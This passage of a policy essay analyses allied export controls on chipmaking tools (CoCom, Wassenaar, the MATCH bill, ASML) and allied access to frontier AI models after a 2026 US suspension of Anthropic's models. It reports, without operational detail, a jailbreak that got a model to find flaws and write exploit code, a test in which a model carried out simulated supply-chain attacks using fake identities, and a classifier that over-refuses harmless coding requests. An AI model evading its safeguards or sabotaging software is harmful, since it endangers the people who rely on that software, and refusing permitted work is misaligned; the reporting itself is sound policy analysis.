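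In an invented example, countries A, B and C each have one toolmaker, and the three firms make interchangeable machines. Each firm sells 30 a year to the same foreign buyer and earns a profit of 3. Each government values a complete block on sales at 4 a year and a partial one at nothing. If A and B stop selling, C's firm can double its output within a year and triple it later.

| Situation | Machines the buyer gets | A and B get | C gets |
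|---|---|---|---|
| All three sell | 90 | 3 each | 3 |
| A and B stop; C doubles its output | 60 | 0 each | 6 |
| A and B stop; C triples its output | 90 | 0 each | 9 |
| All three stop | 0 | 4 each | 4 |

All three governments prefer a complete block to free sales. But once A and B have stopped selling, C does better by continuing to sell, and its reward for doing so grows from 2 in the first year to 5 later. By then the buyer has as many machines as before, and A and B have given up their profits for nothing. In practice even a partial block has some value, because the buyer loses time.

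If C's machines need a part that only A makes, A may be able to remove C's gain from holding out by threatening to withhold that part. The threat works until C's firm finds a substitute.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, Western governments tried to prevent holdouts through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began in Paris in 1949 as an informal body without a treaty, and kept lists of goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. It closed in 1994 and was replaced two years later by the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had a broader membership and much looser rules.

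| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at the end: NATO states except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia | 42, including Russia but not China or Taiwan |
| Adding an item to the list | All must agree | All must agree |
| Selling a listed item | Any member could veto another's sale to a target country | Each member decides for itself |
| Enforcement | National law | National law; members tell each other about some refusals |

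CoCom worked by consensus, as Wassenaar does, but disagreement had the opposite effect. A CoCom member needed an exception to sell a listed machine to Moscow, so the others could block the sale by objecting. A Wassenaar member can make the sale even if the others object, and disagreement over the list prevents new controls.

Even CoCom, the stricter of the two forums, could not punish violations itself and relied on its largest member, the United States, to do so. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg broke CoCom rules by supplying the Soviet Union with equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers. The main penalty came from the US Congress, which barred the firms responsible from the American market for three years.

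Wassenaar's consensus rule became a bigger obstacle as governments focused on China. Russia can block any addition to the control list, and since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 members have struggled to agree on new technologies. Several of them, including the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, responded in 2024 by adding similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools to their own laws. A small group can move faster, but it can't require supplier countries outside it to adopt the same controls.

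### What the three governments restricted from 2023

The United States moved first, in October 2022, by restricting equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced chips and barring American citizens and residents from helping those factories without a licence. In January 2023 it reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan. The three governments published no joint text, and each then wrote its own rules.

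| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | October 2022, with large additions in 2023 and 2024 | September 2023, with additions in 2024 and 2025 | July 2023 |
| Equipment | Many types, plus almost anything bound for a restricted factory | Newer immersion machines and some deposition tools; later, older immersion models and some measuring tools | 23 types, from cleaning and deposition to lithography and etching |
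| Destinations | China and other countries of concern | All countries outside the EU, with licences decided case by case | All countries, with simpler licences for friendly ones |
| Servicing installed machines in advanced Chinese factories | Barred for American toolmakers | Allowed | Allowed |

Each list partly reflects what the country's own firms sell. The Dutch list is short because ASML dominates Dutch exports of chipmaking equipment, while Japan's is longer because its firms make tools for many production steps. The more serious difference was that the United States restricted sales by both the type of machine and the factory buying it, whereas the Netherlands and Japan mainly restricted types of machine. A Dutch tool too old to be listed could therefore still be sold to a factory that American toolmakers were barred from supplying.

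The last row of the table matters most today because chipmaking machines need constant adjustment, spare parts and software updates. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron can still maintain tools in Chinese factories known to produce advanced chips, while Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA cannot. The United States had adopted stricter rules first and given its allies time to catch up. ChinaTalk adds that it has not substantively updated its own equipment controls since December 2024.

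Chinese firms used the delay to buy more equipment. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. Hindustan Times reports an estimate that the stock of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. More than half of them therefore arrived after all three countries' controls had taken effect. Many of these sales were presumably legal, since the controls covered only the better models.

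The controls have made advanced chip production in China costly and limited, but the machines already there can still make some AI chips. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, uses DUV machines to make processors for Huawei. Industry insiders estimate that about 40% of these chips are usable, compared with the usual 80%. A Bernstein analyst thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with these tools.

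### How US law reaches a Dutch machine

American export law applies to some goods that never pass through the United States. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product falls under US law if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25% for China. The foreign direct product rule covers products made with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. It covers much more than the de minimis rule because few factories operate without American technology, and it also applies to the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan.

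During Trump's first term, Washington needed Dutch cooperation to stop an EUV machine from going to a Chinese customer, because the machine had too little American content for the United States to block the sale itself. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by amuse on X, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister. The Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

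In 2020 the Trump administration used the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from chips made abroad. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule to chipmaking equipment. A listed foreign-made machine may now need a US licence for export to China if it contains even one chip made with American technology, as nearly every modern machine does.

But BIS exempted equipment shipped from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, on the understanding that their own controls had or would have a similar effect. ASML can therefore ship a listed machine from the Netherlands under a Dutch licence, whereas shipping the same machine from South Korea could require an American licence. South Korea, Singapore and Israel, all later founding members of Pax Silica, were not among the 33.

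Under a separate exemption introduced in September 2024, countries that adopt the same controls as the United States on certain items, such as quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking tools, can receive those items from American firms without a licence. Together the two exemptions come close to a club rule, because a state that controls its exports gets easier access to these American items and keeps the right to issue its own licences. However, the United States alone judges whether another country's controls are equivalent, and it can withdraw either exemption.

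### The MATCH bill

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH, would attach a deadline to the exemption for allied toolmakers. Republican and Democratic sponsors introduced it in April 2026. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), differs in its timetable from the Senate's, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Both follow the same steps:

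1. **List the targets.** Officials identify equipment that China and other countries of concern cannot yet make in large volumes at comparable quality, and the factories to cut off. They have 90 days in the House version and 60 in the Senate's.
2. **Negotiate.** They ask supplier governments for controls with the "same practical effect" as American ones.
3. **Judge the result.** After 240 days (House) or 150 days (Senate), they decide whether each ally has complied. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 or 90 days respectively.
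4. **Impose.** If an ally has not complied, the Commerce Department must apply US controls to its firms' machines and require licences for servicing. The House text suggests removing the existing exemptions as one way to do this.
5. **Lift or restore.** If the ally later adopts equivalent controls, Commerce may lift the American ones. It must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its own.

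The Senate text also requires officials to certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm national security. The House version expires after five years. Both leave room for sales to factories that foreign companies already own in China, which protects South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers as well as their suppliers.

The bill is not yet law. Its sponsors tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. In early December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to publish and pass the combined package, and the White House could lobby for changes.

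Eastland reports that the law would make one concession to toolmakers by requiring American permission to service restricted machines instead of banning servicing outright. Reports differ on the deadline for allies in the final text. Hindustan Times puts it at eight months, as in the House version, which would give the Netherlands and Japan until late August 2027 if the bill became law at the end of December 2026.

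The same defence package contains the OVERWATCH bill on chip sales. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports a complaint that Washington wants Dutch firms to give up sales to China while American firms sell advanced chips there. Passing both bills would partly address that complaint.

### ASML and the European objections

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. IO+ gives 33% for 2025, perhaps because it counts sales of machines but not services. By either count, ASML depends less on China than it did when Chinese buying peaked, but it still has substantial sales there to lose.

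ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14 to 15% and operating income by 16 to 17%. Based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the company would lose about €4.6 to €4.9 billion in revenue a year. This is large compared with its total Chinese sales, presumably because few customers would buy a machine that its maker could not maintain. The estimate does not apply directly to the softened bill, whose effect depends on how many servicing licences the US government grants.

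Dassen also argues that further limits would speed up China's development of competing tools. ASML has an obvious interest in that argument, but it could still be right. Hindustan Times adds that Chinese sales help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead, and that a broad DUV ban would also reduce the supply of ordinary chips for cars and household electronics. On this view the bill is too broad, since many of the machines it covers would never make an AI chip.

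The Dutch government objects mainly to who decides on exports. It has called the bill's reach over foreign firms "unacceptable" and prefers to judge each export licence separately. Although the Netherlands is a member of Pax Silica, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said on a visit to Beijing on 25 November 2026 that his government was focused on making sure the bill did not pass.

Five days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of POLITICO's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential parts. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, went furthest, saying the EU would "have a response" if the law hurt European companies, though he did not say what it would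 be (The Straits Times, *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*).

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed". He also defended Europe's existing controls as effective, with "no leakage" (Euronews, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*, 2026). He may be right about illegal exports, but the American complaint is mostly about sales and servicing that Dutch and Japanese law permits.

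### Does pressure tighten controls or weaken the coalition?

Supporters of MATCH argue that allies tighten their controls only when Washington makes them. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, says the deadline would close the gap between American and allied controls. In a statement from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, complains that stricter rules at home put American companies last. A and B in the example are in the position he describes, and the difference over servicing remains after four years of waiting.

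Past US pressure has produced results. The Dutch stopped the EUV sale after Pompeo intervened. In 2023 the United States began to require licences for two older ASML immersion models, and in September 2024 the Netherlands brought both under its own licensing. The Dutch may have acted partly to regain authority over their own exports, but the licence requirement remains and Dutch officials now enforce it.

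Both requests were much narrower than the MATCH bill. One concerned a single type of machine, and the other named two models. The bill would cover most of the immersion machines that ASML can still sell to China, along with the maintenance of installed ones, and would set a date for compliance.

In 1982 the Reagan administration extended US controls to European firms that used American technology to build equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy refused to cooperate, and France ordered its companies to honour their contracts. Reagan lifted the sanctions within five months, when the allies agreed to study tighter controls on strategic goods. ASML would find it harder to openly defy Washington than the pipeline companies did. Its subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for its machines, so Washington could cut off a part that ASML cannot quickly replace.

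That leverage is strong in the short term but could weaken with use. Using it would give European toolmakers a reason to replace American parts, and European officials less reason to share what they know about customers in China. The United States needs that information because an American regulator cannot easily tell what a Dutch engineer did in a Shanghai factory. The bill would therefore most likely bring tighter controls within a year or two and less willing cooperation afterwards, although nobody can yet measure the loss of cooperation.

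amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that opposes the bill, makes a different objection. The president can already deny licences and press allies, and he can offer them something in return, but MATCH would limit which bargains he may accept. Supporters could reply that a threat is more believable when the president cannot withdraw it. That is a fair point about the threat, but the bill does little to make the reward believable. Commerce "shall" impose controls on an ally that refuses and only "may" lift them once it complies.

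The Senate text calls a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives the best and most sustainable way to align controls, but neither version of the bill specifies an incentive. MATCH raises the penalty for staying out and leaves the benefit of joining almost unchanged. By contrast, a club could offer the Netherlands and Japan assured access to chips or models to compensate for their lost sales. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to discuss the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

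## Access to the models themselves

Guaranteed access to American models could compensate the Netherlands for lost equipment sales, but only if the Dutch trusted the guarantee. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those of allied countries, from Anthropic's two most capable models, and within hours the company switched both off worldwide. The model offered to the general public returned on 1 July, but the EU's cybersecurity agency did not get access to the other, less restricted model until September.

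### Five levels of access

A state with "access" to a model may have anything from a chat window to a copy of the weights.

| Level | What the recipient can do | What could leak | How easily the supplier can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Ask questions, write code and build products, within the developer's safeguards | Answers that a rival can use to train its own model; ways around the safeguards | Within hours |
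| Use with fewer safeguards | Also do restricted work, such as searching its own software for flaws that attackers could exploit | Working attack code; logins that outsiders misuse | Within hours, though the user still knows the flaws it found |
| Testing by a government institute | Measure dangerous abilities, often before release | Secret results; weak points in the safeguards | The supplier can refuse to hand over the next model |
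| Hosting on a member's territory | Have the model run in a local data centre, under local law | The weights, through theft or seizure | Remotely, unless the host takes control of the machines |
| Possession of the weights | Run, study and change the model without the supplier | The whole model, in any number of copies | Practically never |

The first two levels can use the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards. Fable comes with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations may use it. A club could therefore offer Fable to every member's citizens and still withhold the capabilities a national cybersecurity agency most wants.

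Testing shows a government what the country's banks and hospitals may soon have to defend themselves against, though it gives the government nothing to offer its citizens. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the model's launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

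The supplier also receives information from its customers. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. If a foreign ministry used Fable, an American company would hold a month of the ministry's work with the model.

A country that hosts AI infrastructure can still lose access to the models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites OpenAI's infrastructure projects in the UAE and Norway as examples of Washington's preference for bilateral partnerships. But the June directive covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so even a Norwegian using Fable on a server in Norway would have lost access.

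Holding the weights is the only way to stop depending on the supplier, so suppliers seldom share them. The Trump administration declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting the most advanced closed weights, and formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026. Even without such a control, developers have their own reasons to keep their weights.

### From Project Glasswing to the directive

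Anthropic first showed Mythos in April 2026. The company let only vetted organisations use the model because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their systems before attackers had comparable tools. ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026) puts the group at about 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft but none from the EU. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that AISI was among the first testers outside the United States.

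In early June Anthropic set out to add 150 organisations to the programme, from more than 15 countries and sectors such as healthcare, communications, power and water. It is unclear how many of the foreign organisations were already using Mythos when the directive came. A Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, says they had access before then, while Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes the expansion as still to come.

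On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the government may classify the benchmarks used to decide which models the order covers, so outsiders might never learn them.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

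Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American firms Cisco and Dragos, still had a preview version of Mythos a week later. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not have access, because the directive had ended Anthropic's offer within days, after weeks of negotiation.

### Washington's reasons and legal basis

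Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A report by Amazon researchers led to the letter. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. With it, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

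Anthropic replied that this was not unusual. In its own tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the jailbreak gave Chinese intelligence nothing it could not already get from a Chinese model.

The government could still reasonably worry that others would find worse jailbreaks than the one researchers had found. Anthropic itself expects that somebody will eventually discover a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. But that is a reason to restrict Fable for everyone until the safeguards improve. A rule based on nationality keeps out a Dutch bank's security team while still letting an American criminal use the model. The most likely explanation for the rule is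 that export law, which works by nationality and destination, was the fastest tool available.

Whether export law covers the use of a model is disputed. Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on rules against diversion to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that the government was, for the first time, treating a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology and counting remote use as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software without receiving the underlying technology is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

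Members of the US House of Representatives raised similar doubts within a week. Their letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), called the step "a significant new application of export control authorities". Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down.

The form of the directive matters for a club as much as its content. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS can send such a letter without publishing a rule or asking for comments, so an ally would have no draft to object to and might first hear of the restriction when its users can no longer log in.

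### Trusted partners in Evian and in Washington

The G7 leaders met in the French resort of Evian three days after the directive. On the sidelines of the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several governments talked to Lutnick about letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. They argued that allies with better tools could build stronger defences against China.

The partners could have been countries or companies, and a club's members would need to know which. If a country qualifies, its government can promise access to its hospitals and banks. If individual companies qualify, Washington or the developer chooses among them, and their own government may have no say.

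The G7 reached no agreement on access to the models. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes the talks as exploratory, and a later meeting between the leaders and AI executives was also inconclusive. No solid evidence supports the claim that Washington insisted on separate licences for each country. Neither Reuters nor The Next Web reported such a demand, and the first exemptions went to organisations, not countries.

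Lutnick granted those exemptions on 26 June, allowing "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the partners were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States. A German engineer at one of those companies could therefore use Mythos even though the German government could not. Lutnick kept the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

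On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide the next day, with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and also refuses more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic made four commitments to the US government:

- to give its evaluators early access to important new models and their safeguards;
- to warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
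- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work with it and other developers on a common, voluntary security standard.

Access to Mythos 5 resumed only for American organisations. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government about the foreign partners in Glasswing. Although the licence requirement had ended, the government still influenced which foreigners could use the model. No allied government was part of the settlement or received a promise about any future suspension.

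### What allies have received since

Since then, access has come in pieces, from different companies and on different terms.

| When (2026) | Recipient | What it received | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 July | European Commission | GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work | Mythos |
| 1 July | Users worldwide | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| September | ENISA | Mythos 5, for testing | The newer Mythos 5.1 |
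| September | AISI | GPT-6 Astra, for testing | Mythos 5.1 |
| October | AISI | Washington's consent to early testing of American models | Any duty on developers to provide them |

ENISA's access became public on 10 September, 90 days after the directive and more than three months after Anthropic first proposed it. The directive was one cause of the delay, but the two sides also spent months arguing over the type and scope of access. By the time they finished, Anthropic had a newer version that ENISA could not use. Any guarantee of access that names a particular model would become outdated just as quickly.

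Britain's experience is more worrying for allies because AISI had long worked with American developers. In late September the White House asked companies including OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving AISI new models before release. It wanted American companies' systems to have their first safety checks in the United States, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The companies did not object. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that the administration had reversed the request by 11 October. News of the reversal comes from one newspaper, and neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented.

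Kommersant adds that Anthropic limited AISI's access to Mythos 5.1 after the White House's request. But Business Standard had reported on 10 September, before the request was supposedly made, that AISI did not have the model. Either the White House had intervened earlier than the reports suggest, or Anthropic first held the model back for its own reasons. According to ECO, a British official told the Financial Times that security officials feared the restriction was a sign of things to come.

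In the same month, AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that others rely on. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, notes that it invented fake identities to do so and touched no real systems. American users benefit from such findings too, so withholding models from a competent foreign tester also hurts the United States.

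OpenAI released Astra in stages from 3 September. Approved participants in Daybreak, its cyberdefence programme, could use it for authorised security testing, and other paying customers were to follow within days (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model had been through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. On 5 November the company added a specialised model for vetted defenders (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). It is unclear which foreign organisations other than AISI have received the restricted capabilities of either model.

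Anthropic and OpenAI both sell a guarded model to the public and offer stronger cyber tools to organisations that they or the government have approved. Vetting each organisation makes sense for security, because a careless power company is a risk whatever its nationality. But it does not fit easily into an agreement among states. If Italy joined a club and OpenAI turned down an Italian power company, Italy would have no obvious way to complain.

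The rules for approval are also hard to find out. The US government runs its own "trusted partner" programme for companies that want models before release, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports uncertainty over how to join. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's approach, argues that the June executive order merely standardises what developers were already doing. That is a fair description of the order, but not of the directive that came ten days later, which had little to do with any standard.

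### How allies and analysts reacted

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe. The Commission nonetheless signed the Pax Silica declaration the same month, while its access to Mythos was still blocked. It kept negotiating with Anthropic and sent a delegation to Washington to plan a dialogue on technology, including frontier models. Its spokesperson said EU legislation was not up for negotiation.

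The clearest Canadian reactions came from companies. Legion said in its lawsuit that the loss of Fable had seriously harmed its business. A.J. Bhadelia, who heads government affairs at the Canadian AI developer Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, use American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models and gains if governments think this way, but the Commission's behaviour fits Bhadelia's description.

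The UAE, which has benefited from bilateral chip deals, also wanted more say. Its assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that partners should be included so that they could apply similar standards to the technology "rather than having something that gets imposed".

Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the directive to do lasting commercial damage. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares it with the Snowden leaks of 2013, which exposed American surveillance of internet traffic. Kerry was acting Secretary of Commerce at the time. President Obama alarmed foreigners by reassuring Americans that the programme did not apply to them. His administration later declassified documents, appointed an independent review and gave foreigners additional safeguards, but distrust persisted,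 and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States.

The comparison supports Kerry's point that later reforms only partly restore trust. It is less useful for predicting lost sales, since Europe still depends heavily on American technology companies more than a decade after Snowden. Customers who distrust a supplier can leave only if they have an alternative. The directive may speed up European plans for independent models, but in June no European model could replace Mythos.

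In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence think tank, is more concerned with who decides. She accepts that frontier AI deserves attention from security officials and that there are good reasons for tiers of access. But she objects that companies and governments set the tiers case by case, without published criteria or any recourse for those denied access. She contrasts the American executive order with the EU's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office a published legal power to request information and evaluate general-purpose models. That power is limited by developers' reluctance to open their models to a regulator and by the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

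RUSI also warns of capture. A developer that negotiates alone with Washington, as Anthropic did in June, can hardly refuse its requests, whereas a shared standard would give all developers a basis for refusing. The companies' silence in September, when the White House asked them to leave out AISI, is consistent with this.

Chatham House, another British think tank, argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes and defenders leaves the United States no better prepared for a crisis. It adds that restricting a model just before release does not slow development of the next one. Both arguments are stronger for testing access than for access to tools like Mythos, because each additional user gives attackers another chance to steal a login.

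### What a dependable access clause would need

In the earlier illustration of the joining condition, the benefit of membership to a state was 10, complying took away 4, and staying out was worth 5, so the state needed a benefit of at least 9 to join. If it expected to lose access to the model for 18 days a year, as Fable's users did in June, the benefit would fall by about 5%, to 9.5, and it would still join. If it expected to lose access for 90 days, as long as ENISA waited after the directive, the benefit would fall to about 7.5 and it would stay out.

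This assumes that every day of access is worth the same. For a hospital or power grid operator that has built the model into its daily work, even one day without it could be very damaging. Also, nobody knew on 12 June how long the suspension would last.

Ninety minutes is too little notice for a critical service. A clause could require a month's notice for ordinary restrictions and allow immediate suspension in an emergency. The emergency power would need a limit, or the supplier could use it every time. An emergency suspension could lapse after, say, ten days unless the supplier showed the members its evidence, in secret if necessary.

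**Grounds for suspension.** In August, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators asked the administration how it distinguishes isolated jailbreaks and flaws that a developer can fix from capabilities that create an unacceptable risk. Their letter, US Senate (2026), is about American policy, but a club would need to make the same distinction. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that could help. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort those attacks require, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June jailbreak added little to what existing tools allow, so it would score low on the first criterion, and a club using the scale would probably not have suspended Fable. Someone other than the developer would have to do the scoring,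 perhaps AISI together with its American counterpart.

A clause could also require equal treatment, so that a member's users lose a model only when American users lose it too. Something like this happened by accident in June, when American customers lost Fable along with everyone else because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. The general public had it back within three weeks. Foreign users of Mythos, whom Anthropic could identify, waited much longer. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can identify foreign users next time, a ban on them will barely inconvenience Americans, and fewer Americans will press the government to lift it.

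Washington has a serious objection to equal treatment because it can search and prosecute a user in Ohio who passes attack code to a foreign spy, but not one in Warsaw. To address this, members would have to vet sensitive users, keep records and punish diversion themselves. RUSI suggests borrowing old principles of information security, such as giving each user only the access a task requires and only for a limited time.

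**Continuity.** Keeping an older model available is the cheapest protection for critical services. Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout June, and Fable now passes blocked requests to one of them. A clause could oblige developers to support the previous version for a year, so that a hospital would have a weaker service instead of none. Users would also have to test the older version beforehand, since software built around one model does not always work with another. The strongest protection would be a sealed copy of the weights in the member's territory, for use only if access failed, but those weights could be stolen or seized.

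**Appeal.** The senators asked for a process in which affected companies could submit technical evidence, get a decision by a deadline and have it reconsidered. They asked separately how the administration would avoid disrupting users in allied countries, but those users would have no right to appeal. In a club, a member government should be able to appeal, because a developer that depends on Washington's goodwill may prefer to stay quiet. HSF Kramer considers Anthropic's decision to cooperate instead of suing a strategy worth copying. Microsoft, by contrast, has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. That promise is useful, but an American court could still rule against the company.

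An appeal does little good if the president can ignore the result. The senators want Congress to pass a statute governing restrictions on frontier models, which would bind the government more firmly than a declaration like those of Pax Silica. But Congress would almost certainly allow exceptions for emergencies and could change the law later.

Members could instead make their own promises conditional on the supplier keeping its promise. If Washington suspended access without valid grounds, the Netherlands would be free to resume the chipmaking equipment sales it had given up. If the state in the illustration could recover its full compliance cost of 4 whenever it lost access, and could buy a substitute worth 5 elsewhere, a cut-off would leave it no worse off than if it had never joined. It could therefore accept any risk of a cut-off. Real members would recover less. If the state recovered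 only half the cost, it could accept at most a one-in-three chance of a cut-off, compared with one in five if it recovered nothing.

The United States would dislike this arrangement, because a dispute over access to a language model could end with Dutch machines going to Chinese factories. The other members might dislike it too, since they would share that danger without having caused the dispute. A narrower version would release the injured member only from obligations it took on in exchange for model access, and only after it had won an appeal.

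## Shared safety rules inside a club, and risks that cross its borders

Governments that share a powerful model depend on each other to guard it, and on whoever tested it. Amodei wants coalition members to make their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks compatible. Suppose a South Korean company wants to release a model in Japan and France, and all three countries belong to a club. They could align their rules in several ways:

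- **Common standards.** The three governments agree on what to test for and how. Each may still run the test itself, so the company may have to pass it three times.
- **Mutual recognition of tests.** South Korea tests the model, and Japan and France accept the result even if they would have tested it differently. They have to trust the Korean laboratory.
- **Certification of a whole jurisdiction.** An outside body examines South Korea's laws and its regulator. If the country passes, the other two admit any model that the Korean regulator has approved.

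Aviation combines all of these. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum standards, and Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that China recognises a foreign pilot's licence only if the issuing country's requirements at least match ICAO's. The US aviation regulator assesses whole countries and can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight of them falls short.

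Laboratories in many industries already accept each other's work through international accreditation arrangements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which sorts countries into tiers by their AI rules, looks at whether a country's accreditation body has signed such an arrangement. Accreditation shows that a laboratory works carefully, but not that its test for biological danger measures the right thing. Models also change quickly, as the EU's cybersecurity agency found with Mythos 5, so a recognised test result would have to include the model version and safeguards it covered.

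### Certifying a country

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states instead of companies. The system would work like this:

1. **Set the minimum.** Governments agree on standards, which the IAIO develops with national regulators. In one version, states would license frontier models trained with more than, say, 10^24 computing operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
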